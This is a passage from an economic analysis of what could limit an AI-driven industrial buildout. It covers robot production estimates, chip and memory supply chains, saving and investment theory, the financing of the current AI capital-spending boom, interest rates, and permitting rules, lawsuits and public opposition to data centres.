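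Binder's transition model gives a similar number using a different method. In it, the stock of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Comparing the two estimates requires converting yearly output into a stock. If output rose at a steady percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 5–10 million over three years, manufacturers would have made roughly 4.5–7.5 million humanoids by then. A fourth year of growth at the same rate would bring the total to 13–28 million, with Binder's 20 million near the middle of that range.

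That agreement is encouraging, because Binder works from national accounts while Denain and Rivière count factories and gears. But the agreement covers only the first four years, and Binder's figure of 20 million robots does not allow for construction time. His later figures depend on robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière leave out. If one robot replaces about four workers, as Binder assumes, 20 million robots would do the work of 80 million people, so robot numbers would probably limit growth less than energy or metals would.

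### From lithography machines to finished chips

Robots also need AI to direct them, and AI runs on chips that pass through a long chain of suppliers. The chain starts with lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data very quickly. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

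Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging limited AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then became the main limit. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. They could get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, but they couldn't get more HBM this way because they were already buying nearly all of it.

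Memory is still in shortest supply in late 2026. Cortex Advisory (2026) cites projections that the shortfall in TSMC's packaging will shrink from about 20% early in the year to 10% by the end. Logic chips may be next to run short. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand for AI chips remained large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company plans to invest $60–64 billion this year. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, but a newly announced extra plant will not start volume production until the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

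### How long the memory shortage could last

On 28 October 2026 SK Hynix said it expected demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. It blamed the difficulty of the newest manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build plants, according to TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026). One new $13 billion complex is not due to open until 2030, according to 24tv.ua's *SK Hynix сказали, коли закінчиться дефіцит оперативної пам’яті*.

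Other companies give earlier dates or none. Samsung expects the shortage to last until at least 2028. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* (2026) reports that the head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, said on 2 November that supply and demand could balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

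All these companies benefit if customers expect scarcity. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix has just had record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion. Prices are better evidence of a real shortage. The contract price of a common two-gigabyte memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Micron estimates that a humanoid could need 200 gigabytes or more. At those prices, 200 gigabytes would have cost about $870 in October 2025 and would now cost $4,800, a substantial addition to Binder's $30,000 robot. A shortage until 2028 therefore seems likely, but one that lasts until 2030 is much less certain.

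SK Hynix expects sales of ordinary working memory (DRAM), measured by volume, to grow by around 25% in 2027, and says that supply sets this limit, according to 조 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망"*. At that rate, volume would double about every three years. The supply for AI can grow faster for a while, because manufacturers can make less memory for phones and computers. A Samsung executive said that HBM could rise from 20% of DRAM production to almost 30% in 2027, so HBM output could grow by

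1.25 × (30 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.9 times

in one year. But Engadget reports that data centres already take about 70% of the world's DRAM. Giving them the rest would raise their supply by only 43%, and after that it could grow no faster than total production.

### Would chips limit an industrial explosion?

Some people who follow the chip industry expect it to be the main limit on an industrial explosion, because it has few suppliers and expands slowly. The chip analyst Dylan Patel made the supply argument in most detail in a March 2026 interview, although he was discussing AI computing rather than physical output. He said that a chip plant takes two to three years to build and a data centre less than one, and that by 2028 or 2029 the number of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines will limit AI computing.

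Patel calculates that the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre require about 2 million EUV exposures, each covering a whole wafer. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures

One gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. Together they cost around $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. Patel expects ASML to raise its output from about 70 machines a year to slightly over 100 by 2030. The world would then have about 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

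ASML can't expand production just by hiring more people, because its suppliers depend on rare skills. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, which must be almost perfect. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them. But he also says that ASML and its suppliers haven't really tried to expand as fast as they can, because they don't believe the largest forecasts of demand.

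ASML's expansion plans have become more ambitious since March. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and is now looking for ways to exceed that. If both 30% increases apply to EUV machines, output would reach about 118 a year in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030, so his ceiling is less firm than it sounded. Still, growth of 30% a year doubles output only every 2.6 years, which is too slow for an economy that doubles every year and needs chips in fixed proportion to its output.

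Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy would need, and that firms can make up for long lead times by building capacity in advance. His figures support the first claim. Replacing a dollar of yearly labour takes about five cents of data-centre capital, roughly half of it chips. In the one-industry example with wages at 30% of output, those chips would be worth about 0.7% of yearly output (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.49), or 1% of all capital. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, chips would make up about 6% of all capital.

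We can also use this example to test the second claim. Suppose resources for chips are tied up for three years before the chips start work, while everything else is immediate. If the economy grows steadily at rate g, the chips then cost e^(3g) times as much as they would without the delay. This lowers the growth rate from 0.57 to 0.54 a year, or from 0.33 to 0.30 at ten times the cost. Binder seems right about the long run, as long as other firms can eventually learn to make EUV machines and their mirrors, or ASML can keep expanding.

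In the first years after full automation, chip output would depend on plants and machines that firms had ordered before it arrived. Whether that output was enough would depend on how much computing an AI worker needs. Binder's server draws about 12 kilowatts and replaces 130 people, so a gigawatt of servers would replace about 11 million. The next table also applies this ratio to the 120 gigawatts of data centres that the IEA expects developers to add by 2030.

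| Computing needed per worker | Workers replaced by 1 gigawatt | Workers replaced by 120 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's central figure | 11 million | 1.3 billion |
| 10 times as much | 1.1 million | 130 million |
| 100 times as much | 110,000 | 13 million |

These numbers are too high because they ignore cooling and assume that the servers do nothing else, although newer chips do more work per watt. Under the central estimate, the current AI boom would provide enough chips for the early years of a buildout without any further expansion. If AI workers needed 100 times as much computing, 120 gigawatts would support only enough of them to replace about as many people as US factories employ, and a shortage of chips could slow growth for several years.

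Some companies have begun to build ahead of demand. ASML's customers are asking about machines for 2029 and 2030, and Epoch AI notes reports that large buyers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. Memory makers remain cautious because of the last slump. SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won in 2023, and TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* argues that a company approving a new plant has to believe that demand will outlast several generations of AI products. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report that TSMC is considering making advanced memory itself, at the request of its largest customer, Nvidia. If TSMC goes ahead, it would become the fourth large supplier and reduce the industry's dependence on the three cautious ones, but probably not before the end of the decade.

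## Savings, finance and the willingness to invest

Memory makers hesitate to build plants because they have to pay for them years before they know how much memory customers will buy. Anyone who builds a factory, mine or power station faces the same problem. A buildout needs workers, machines and materials that would otherwise have made things for people to consume. It also needs investors who will pay for those resources before the returns are certain.

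Finance can't replace the workers and equipment needed for investment. Suppose every builder and toolmaker is already busy, and a government lends robot companies $1 trillion. If households keep buying as much as before, the companies can only outbid existing customers, so machine prices rise but the number of machines increases little. At other times, builders and steelworks can sit idle because nobody will finance a factory.

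### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much a nation should save. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains, the problem is to divide output at each date between consumption and investment. With a fixed number of workers, extra machines earn less and less, which weakens the case for saving. In a fully automated economy, capital can keep reproducing itself at the same rate, and the best growth rate is

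g = (λ − ρ)/η

- g is the growth rate of output and consumption.
- λ (lambda) is the return on reinvested output, which here is Binder's maximum growth rate.
- ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, because they are impatient or may not live to enjoy it.
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about η%.

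The rule comes from comparing the value of consuming a unit of output now with the value of investing it. Investment earns λ a year, but people will be richer later, which reduces the value of the extra consumption by ηg a year, and they discount it by a further ρ. They have no reason to save more or less when λ = ρ + ηg, which rearranges into the rule. After replacing worn-out capital, they reinvest a share g/λ of output.

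*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites estimates of η between about 1 and 2, including a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35. Binder's results match η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1. At η = 1.5, a person whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar only 35% as much as before. With λ at 0.59, his rate after construction lags and costlier extraction,

g = (0.59 − 0.1)/1.5 ≈ 0.33

which is close to the 0.32 he reports. If equipment ran every hour of the week, λ would be 0.95 and g would be 0.57, a doubling time of 1.2 years. The next table keeps λ at 0.59 and changes the other two values. The share of output reinvested is in brackets.

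| | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 0.57 (97%) | 0.49 (83%) | 0.29 (49%) |
| η = 1.5 | 0.38 (64%) | 0.33 (55%) | 0.19 (33%) |
| η = 2 | 0.29 (48%) | 0.25 (42%) | 0.15 (25%) |

The doubling time ranges from 1.2 years in the top left to 4.8 years in the bottom right. A ρ of 0.1 is already high for ordinary impatience. Binder allows for a high value because a world with autonomous AI might be unstable, and people save less if they expect a war or catastrophe to destroy what they have built. A ρ of 0.3 would mean roughly a 26% chance each year of losing everything.

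The rule is a weak guide to what people would actually do. Economists estimate η from choices made in economies growing at a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether the same values apply at 30% or more. With η at 1 and ρ at zero, the rule implies that people should reinvest everything and never consume, which is absurd. Binder doesn't rely on it heavily either. In modelling the transition from today's economy, he tries a range of reinvestment shares because he sees no good reason to trust any particular theory of saving.

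### What different reinvestment shares would do

In the transition model, the share that people reinvest matters less at first than the Ramsey rule suggests. The table shows how long energy output takes to double, assuming no construction lags and equipment that runs around the clock.

| Share of output reinvested | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | about 1.4 years more |
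| 50% | 2.6 years | 1.9 years more |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 2.8 years more |
| 20% | just under 6 years | not given |

Reinvesting more than about 70% adds almost nothing, because the economy can't turn what people give up into machines. If everyone stopped eating out, kitchens and waiters would be idle, but there would be no additional lathes. For the first few years, the plants that make machinery and metal limit growth, and they can expand only so fast however much people save. The model also keeps consumption at or above today's level, so the economy can't reinvest everything at the start even if people want to.

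Saving matters more once the economy has the right mix of industries. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would then double every 20 months, compared with roughly every year at full reinvestment. In the transition model, an economy that reinvests 60–80% of its output overtakes low-saving economies in consumption within a few years.

Binder thinks that reinvesting half is, if anything, a low guess, because countries and companies would compete. In his example, two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output after two years. This argument is good for the later years of a buildout but much weaker for the first doubling, when raising reinvestment from 50% to 100% would save about two months.

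Full automation might also raise saving without any rivalry. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would lower labour's share of income. More income would then go to the owners of capital, who tend to save more of it than workers do. But governments might tax the owners to support people who had lost their jobs, who would spend most of the money.

### How much countries invest now

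Private investment in the United States is about 18% of GDP. In China, total investment has been around 40% of GDP for most of the past two decades. Both figures are gross, so they include spending to replace worn-out capital, which takes up a large part of investment when the share is low.

The earlier example of a one-industry economy shows why. Its GDP is $50 a year after subtracting the cost of materials, and it has to invest $7 of that, or 14%, just to maintain its $70 of machinery.

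| Share of GDP invested | New machinery after replacement | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (United States) | $2 | 0.03 | 24 years |
| 40% (China) | $13 | 0.19 | 3.7 years |
| 57% (half of output after replacement) | $21.50 | 0.31 | 2.3 years |

Even with free labour, this economy would grow only about 3% a year if it invested as much as Americans do now. Running the machinery for longer would help a lot, which is partly why Binder's transition model still doubles energy output in under six years at a 20% investment rate. But the American saving rate is far too low for the economy to double every year. China's saving rate would allow very fast growth, although some Chinese investment goes into housing rather than machinery.

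Wars show that governments can redirect output quickly. The United States devoted about 2% of its output to defence in 1940. At their wartime peaks, the United States devoted roughly 40% and the Soviet Union more than half. The American increase was easier because many workers and factories had been idle, while the Soviet increase brought severe hunger. Most of the spending also went on weapons and soldiers, which don't produce anything. A government that treated a buildout like a war could probably reach the 50% row of Binder's table, but a democracy at peace seems unlikely to choose this before growth had made people richer.

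### Why investors wait

Households may save enough and investors may still hold back, because they can't undo a factory. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and has no other use. There is an even chance that demand will appear, in which case the plant will earn $300 million over its life. Otherwise it will earn nothing. An investor who builds now makes, on average,

0.5 × $300 million − $100 million = $50 million

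An investor who waits a year to find out, and builds only if demand appears, makes

0.5 × ($300 million − $100 million) = $100 million

So waiting is the better choice, even though building now is profitable on average. Economists call the difference in expected profit the option value of waiting. The example leaves out interest and anything the investor loses by being late. If competitors took enough customers during the wait to cut the plant's earnings by a third, the two choices would be equally good.

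When returns are very high, investors lose more by waiting. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. An investor could buy a hundred such robots, see whether they worked, and buy thousands more by the next quarter. A robot can also be moved to another job if the first business using it fails.

That reasoning is less convincing for the slow parts of the supply chain. Owners of copper mines or plants for lithography mirrors have to commit money for years, and these assets are worth little if demand disappoints. The owners would also have to guess what rivals were building, because their own returns would depend on it.

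Expanding quickly also costs more than expanding slowly, because firms pay overtime, train people in a hurry and outbid each other for equipment. Economists call these extra costs adjustment costs. If a rush tripled the cost of a factory, as happened with gas turbines, a 60% annual return would fall to 20%. A rush therefore weakens the incentive to invest, although the high prices encourage suppliers to expand.

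### The cost of being a year early

Fast growth makes mistakes of timing more dangerous. A company with revenue of $30 billion might sign contracts for next year's computing worth two-thirds of the revenue it expects that year. If it expects revenue to grow by 20%, it commits $24 billion, which it can still pay if the growth arrives a year late. If it expects revenue to triple, it commits $60 billion, and a one-year delay would leave it $30 billion short even if its forecast was otherwise correct.

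The company could commit less, but it would lack the computing capacity to serve its customers if the forecast came true. Firms with large profits from other businesses can take the risk more easily.

Recent plans suggest that the largest AI developers would rather buy too early than too late. By the end of September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and a further $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Together, these commitments equal more than five years of Alphabet's capital spending at this year's pace. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects that spending to rise markedly in 2027.

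Oracle, which rents out computing, depends more on timing. It plans to add 7 GW of data centres over the next few years and expects its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028. From fiscal 2029 it expects to finance its growth without outside money. If customer demand arrived a year late, Oracle would have to keep raising money when lenders had most reason to doubt it.

### How companies are paying for the current boom

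The present boom shows how much investors will commit to AI before they know the returns. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) finds that the capital spending Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

Some of that increase comes from higher prices for equipment such as memory, so real capacity has grown more slowly than spending. Microsoft had the money to invest but cut its planned spending from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

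Most of the money still comes from the companies' own businesses. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle to the four and finds that the five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Operating cash could have covered about 86% of that total, but only Microsoft's covered all of its own spending. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, with a shortfall of about $163 billion, or 14%, the same share as in the five companies' latest quarter.

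The companies borrow more than these shortfalls, partly because they also pay dividends, buy back shares and repay older debt. The Bank of England expects the large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That equals about two-fifths of the four companies' planned capital spending. Debt probably funds between a seventh and two-fifths of the investment boom at these firms, and a larger share at smaller ones.

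The US Federal Reserve, which counts a wider group of borrowers, found that they had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026 (reported in Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). This was nearly a third of all investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

Much of the obligation doesn't appear as debt at all. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives the Fed's figures for seven large technology companies in the second quarter:

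| Obligation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt on the balance sheet | under $1 trillion |
| Guarantees and contract commitments | over $2 trillion |
| Leases that have not yet begun | nearly $1 trillion |

These leases, contracts and guarantees have grown faster than the companies' debt, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). LaC News24 puts the combined profit of the biggest US technology companies at about $142 billion in the third quarter, or some $570 billion a year at that rate. The two groups of companies are not identical, but the off-balance-sheet obligations are worth roughly five years of profit. The companies will pay them over many years, so their size isn't a sign of insolvency. The obligations are still a large bet, because the companies are counting on strong demand for AI, while most of today's profit comes from advertising,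 shopping, and ordinary software and cloud services.

### What lenders and central banks say

Central banks worry mainly about how the borrowers depend on one another. A chipmaker may invest in a small AI company that uses the money to buy its chips, and may also guarantee the chips' resale value. If the small company fails, the chipmaker loses a customer and its investment, and may have to pay out on the guarantee at the same time. The Fed says these ties could let the largest firms absorb losses and protect everyone else, but could also leave those firms with much more exposure than their balance sheets show. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, related financing vehicles and utilities.

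Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, are choosing data-centre deals more carefully. Borrowers have shelved some planned bond offerings, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*, and the credit-rating agency Moody's warns that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that fall due in 2027–29. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

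The companies' customers are more confident. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. But many customers have been slow to profit from AI, and they could change their plans well before a ten-year lease ends.

The Fed compares the boom with the late 1990s, when telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay cables before there was enough traffic to pay for them. Many of those companies failed, but their cables carried traffic later. A crash in AI investment would also leave the data centres and power plants standing. It would harm a buildout more through its effect on suppliers, who would cancel their expansion plans and might refuse for years to expand again, as gas-turbine makers did after their own slump.

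### Would very high returns attract capital quickly?

Binder expects that capital would "flood in" once AI could do all human work. The current boom supports his view that capital would move quickly. Within three years, computing has grown from a small part of the corporate bond market to nearly a third of it, funded by investors who hoped for high returns but mostly hadn't seen any yet. Robots that visibly paid for themselves within months would be far easier to finance.

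Investment would have to be much larger, however. The four companies' capital spending equals roughly 2% of US GDP, although some of it goes abroad. If investors put 2% of GDP into fully automated factories instead, total output would first double after about 7.5 years in Binder's simple model of a new automated sector, with the values used earlier. At 13% of GDP, it doubled after 4.5 years, so keeping investment at today's share of GDP would delay the doubling by about three years.

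After that, the sector could largely finance itself. A company earning 59% a year on its capital could double in size in 1.2 years by reinvesting its profits. It would need outside money mostly at the start, and again whenever a new kind of plant was too large for its profits to cover. Cautious lenders would therefore probably cause delays, while a low reinvestment share would slow growth for as long as it lasted.

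This depends on the builders keeping their profits. If competition pushed the price of robots down to their cost, the gains would go to the robots' users, who might spend them on consumption, and the builders would have less to reinvest.

### What higher interest rates would do to other investment

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worried that high returns on capital in the automated sector might sharply raise interest rates for everyone else. The Ramsey rule supports this concern. If savers could earn 59% a year by owning robot factories, nobody would lend to a homebuyer at 6% unless the loan were much safer. Rates would have to rise until people no longer wanted to move their money into the automated sector, and long-lived investments would lose the most value. The table shows what an investor would pay for an asset that earns $1 million a year.

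| Interest rate | Asset that lasts 3 years | Asset that lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.7 million | $15.4 million |
| 20% | $2.1 million | $5.0 million |
| 50% | $1.4 million | $2.0 million |

When the interest rate rises from 5% to 50%, the short-lived asset loses about half its value and the long-lived one loses 87%. In a market economy, higher rates therefore move real resources into a buildout without anyone ordering it. Builders would put up fewer houses, schools and bridges, and some of them would work on factories instead.

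People with debts would find high interest rates painful. Britain is a mild example, although the causes there include inflation as well as global borrowing costs. The Bank of England expects 6.5 million households to face higher mortgage payments over the next three years, with a median increase of £100 a month, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Rates of 20% would be far worse, especially for someone who had also lost a job to automation. Governments with large debts would have to refinance them at the new rates, perhaps before faster growth had raised tax revenue. Voters facing such high rates might well demand limits on the buildout.

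Borrowing costs have risen in 2026, but they are still far below these levels. That suggests most investors don't expect an industrial explosion soon, since anyone who did would want a much higher return before lending for thirty years.

High rates would also discourage some of the projects a buildout needs most. If a copper mine takes 13 years to open, each dollar spent at the start must return $1.90 at an interest rate of 5%, but $10.70 at 20% and $195 at 50%. Copper would have to become extremely expensive before anyone started such a mine, so investors would turn first to aluminium, deposits they could open in three years, and designs that used less metal.

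## Permits, rules and public opposition

An investor who can finance a copper mine or a power line still needs permission to build it, and opponents may sue after the project gets approval. The law may also require people to operate or supervise machines, and a government may pause or ban a whole kind of project.

| Rule | Effect on a buildout |
|---|---|
| Approval before construction | Delay if one approval covers many similar plants, slowdown if each plant needs its own |
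| Lawsuits after approval | Delay of unpredictable length, slowdown if opponents sue over most projects |
| People required to run or watch machines | Slowdown, then a ceiling set by the number of people |
| Pause or ban | Delay if temporary, a local ceiling if permanent |

### How long approval takes

The most complete US figures are for studies under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to assess a project's environmental effects before approving or funding it. The most demanding kind of study is an environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) measures how long 1,903 of these took, from the official notice that starts the study to the final statement.

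| Final statement issued | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 | 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time in years | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Finished within two years | 21% | 27% | 39% | 41% |

In 2023 Congress set a limit of two years, or three for exceptionally complex cases. That law can't explain most of the improvement, because the median had already fallen from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021. Agencies had also begun many of the recent statements before the law passed, and the Council expected it to take several more years for the law's full effect to appear in the data. The Council has since withdrawn its government-wide regulations, so each agency now follows its own procedures. The official times may also slightly overstate the improvement, since agencies can do more of the work before they issue the notice that marks the official start.

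Few energy projects go through a detailed federal environmental review. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) finds that 91% of federal decisions on energy projects are exempt from detailed study and take agencies only days or weeks. About 95% of US solar capacity is on private land, where federal review is usually not required. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay, which is probably true of most projects. But the exceptions tend to be large, and they include many of the mines and long power lines that a buildout would need most.

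If the economy doubled every year, it would be 4.6 times as large by the end of a 2.2-year review. Agencies would also have many more reviews to do. They completed about 127 impact statements a year between 2010 and 2024, and if the number of large projects doubled every year, that workload would grow a thousandfold in a decade. AI could draft and check most of the text. Reviewing a standard factory design once could save even more work, because each site would then need only a short supplement. Agencies rarely work this way now. Zapatka and Landau count only 161 such reviews among 1,326 detailed studies of low-carbon energy projects.

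Transmission lines take longer than the typical impact statement. The IEA gives a range of four to eight years for planning and building a line in advanced economies, but the slowest projects take far longer. The developers of SunZia, an 885-kilometre line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and got final approval in 2023. China, where local opponents have fewer ways to stop a project, built a 3,300-kilometre line from Xinjiang to Anhui in under four years once the government had approved it.

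Democracies can also move quickly in an emergency. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany passed a law that shortened public consultation on floating gas terminals and let officials skip the usual environmental impact assessment. Builders finished the jetty at Wilhelmshaven in 194 days, and the terminal opened that December. The project was unusually easy because the terminal was an existing ship, but it still suggests that much of the normal wait is a political choice.

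### Lawsuits after approval

A court can cancel a permit after an agency has granted it. In December 2021 a federal board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court threw out the approval in August 2023, ruling that the board should have studied the effects of drilling and refining more oil. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2025 and told judges to defer to agencies on how broad an environmental review must be. By then the lawsuit had lasted nearly three and a half years, longer than a typical environmental impact statement takes.

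The ruling should make such cases harder to win. It may also shorten the reviews, since agencies often write long ones to protect themselves in court. Over a third of impact statements for energy projects still run past 300 pages, even though Congress set page limits in 2023.

AI could speed up litigation or add to it. If a neighbourhood group could prepare a competent lawsuit for a few dollars, more projects would face one, and the courts would need ways to handle the extra cases.

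### Machines that wait for permission

Driverless vehicles are a clear current example of machines that can do a job before they are legally allowed to. In May 2025 the company Aurora began running heavy trucks without a driver between Dallas and Houston. California had let driverless taxis charge for rides since 2022 but still barred driverless trucks of that size, even though the same trucks were technically capable of driving there.

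Suppliers and insurers can delay automation even after a government has allowed it. Aurora could legally run trucks in Texas with no one in the driver's seat, but within weeks of its starting to do so, the trucks' manufacturer asked it to put a person back in the seat as an observer, and Aurora agreed.

Safety rules written for human drivers also limit the number of self-driving vehicles built without a steering wheel. These vehicles need an exemption from federal standards, and the usual exemption has covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year from each manufacturer, which is enough for a trial but too few for large-scale deployment.

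Regulators have good reason for caution. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

A rule that requires human supervision becomes more restrictive as the number of machines grows. US rules already require licensed operators in the control room of every conventional nuclear reactor. Suppose a similar rule for robots let each person watch ten. The 20 million robots in Binder's transition model would need 2 million supervisors at any moment, or 8.4 million to cover every hour of the week if each worked 40 hours. After four more doublings, the robots would need 134 million supervisors, nearly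 four-fifths of the present US workforce. However cheap robots became, the rule would limit the buildout until regulators let each person watch more machines.

### The backlash against data centres

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first US state to halt large new data centres. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the halt applies to sites of 50 megawatts or more and lasts up to a year, or until the state finishes new environmental standards. The data-centre operator Digital Realty predicted that investment would go elsewhere. The halt was a fairly small loss for the industry because New York had never attracted many of the largest sites.

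Less than three weeks later, Texas also imposed a pause. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) describes the state as the country's fastest-growing data-centre market. On 3 August Governor Abbott told the utility regulator and the grid operator, ERCOT, to audit the data centres waiting for a grid connection and to approve no more until the audit was finished. The audit was to cover each project's finances, owners, power, water and effects on its neighbours. According to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, the regulator had already sent questions to 377 firms, but only 28 replied.

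The figure of 1,800 projects overstates how many the pause is holding back, because it counts every request in the queue, many of them speculative. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centres could face delays. The pause probably doesn't cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, or sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

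Texas also paused environmental permits for data centres on 21 September, but ended that pause in mid-November. The pause on grid approvals appeared to be still in force on 28 November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT has to file its findings by 10 December, and the regulator is due to discuss them a week later. So far the grid pause has delayed developers by about four months, which is short compared with the years many already wait for equipment and power lines. The uncertainty may harm them more, because nobody could tell lenders in August how long the pause would last.

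Local restrictions are more widespread. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* cites a count by the research service Heatmap Pro of more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned data centres. They make up under 3% of all US counties and municipalities, but they are presumably the ones where developers want to build.

American opinion of data centres has worsened quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that 54% of Americans said in the summer that data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January, and 49% said they were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby, up from 30%. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten people opposed having one in their own area, and 48% strongly opposed it.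 Republicans are less hostile than Democrats, but TechRadar reports that opponents still outnumber supporters among Republicans by 43 percentage points.

These polls mostly measure views on having a data centre nearby, so they don't show that most people want a national ban. Many respondents also know little about data centres. In Pew's survey, 12% had never heard of them.

Developers could address some of the objections by spending money. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, and a developer spending tens of billions of dollars on a site can afford quieter fans and recycled water. Robot factories would be harder to defend. Labour unions have tended to support data centres because building them provides well-paid work, but a factory that robots built and ran would not give them that reason for support.

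### What stopped American nuclear power

People often cite nuclear power as an example of rules stopping a technology that works. US utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, then ordered almost none for thirty years. Courts required fuller environmental reviews from 1971, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators demanded changes to plants that were already half built. A utility finished the Shoreham reactor on Long Island in the mid-1980s, but local and state officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The plant cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

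US utilities had started cancelling reactor orders well before the Three Mile Island accident. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until 1973 and then grew less than half as fast, so they no longer needed the plants. High interest rates made long construction projects very expensive. Most plants also had their own design, so builders kept making beginners' mistakes. France had its own safety rules, but a single state utility built more than fifty reactors there from the 1970s to the 1990s, using a few standard designs.

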